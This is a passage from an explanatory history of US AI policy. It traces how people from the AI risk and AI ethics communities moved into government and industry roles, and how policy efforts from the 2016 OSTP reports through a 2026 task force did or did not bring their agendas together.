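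Jason Matheny, the AI risk researchers' best contact in 2016, joined the Biden White House in 2021 and became head of the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, in 2022. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had helped draft parts of Biden's order, including the reporting rule for large models. Christiano was at the AI Safety Institute, so people from the community that had written letters to OSTP were now running part of the government's testing.

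Amodei's access changed the most. In 2016 he was a Google researcher who spoke on the less official day in Pittsburgh. He left for OpenAI soon afterwards, co-founded Anthropic in 2021, and was at the White House as its chief executive when Trump presented the accord in September 2026. Even so, the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company insisted on keeping limits on autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, according to an analysis from Fudan University. A federal appeals court upheld one such designation four days before the White House meeting, although another court had found a parallel one unconstitutional. The best-known company to come out of the AI risk community is now in court partly over mass surveillance, a civil liberties issue that had worried AI Now and the American Civil Liberties Union for years.

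### Did later processes bring the two communities together?

In October 2017 Terah Lyons, who had been the AI subcommittee's executive secretary, became the founding executive director of the Partnership on AI, which large technology companies had set up the year before. Its members included Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute as well as Data & Society and Upturn, but it put fairness and safety in separate working groups, much as OSTP had covered them on separate days. The digital rights group Access Now resigned in 2020, saying it had seen no sign that the Partnership had changed how its corporate members behaved.

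Biden's 2023 order came closest to uniting the two agendas, since it covered both discrimination and the dangers of very capable models. But OMB wrote the rules for agencies, while the Commerce Department dealt with advanced models. Even OMB's "safety-impacting" category, which covered things like power grids and medical devices, included little about the loss of control that concerned AI risk researchers.

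In December 2023, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer brought the AI ethics and AI risk camps together at a closed forum on AI risk and "doomsday scenarios". The guests included the heads of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Data & Society. In May 2024, Schumer and three colleagues published their plan for AI policy, and AI Now and other groups responded with a critical report.

The 2026 task force may do less to connect AI ethics and AI risk. Trump said it would consult consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations as well as companies, according to Fortune. But it asked the president's science advisers for a report on only three subjects: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with military uses, and "model control and accountability". The list includes control, which the October 2016 report kept apart from its discussion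 of superintelligence. Discrimination, which had half a chapter in 2016, is not named and would have to be covered under "accountability".
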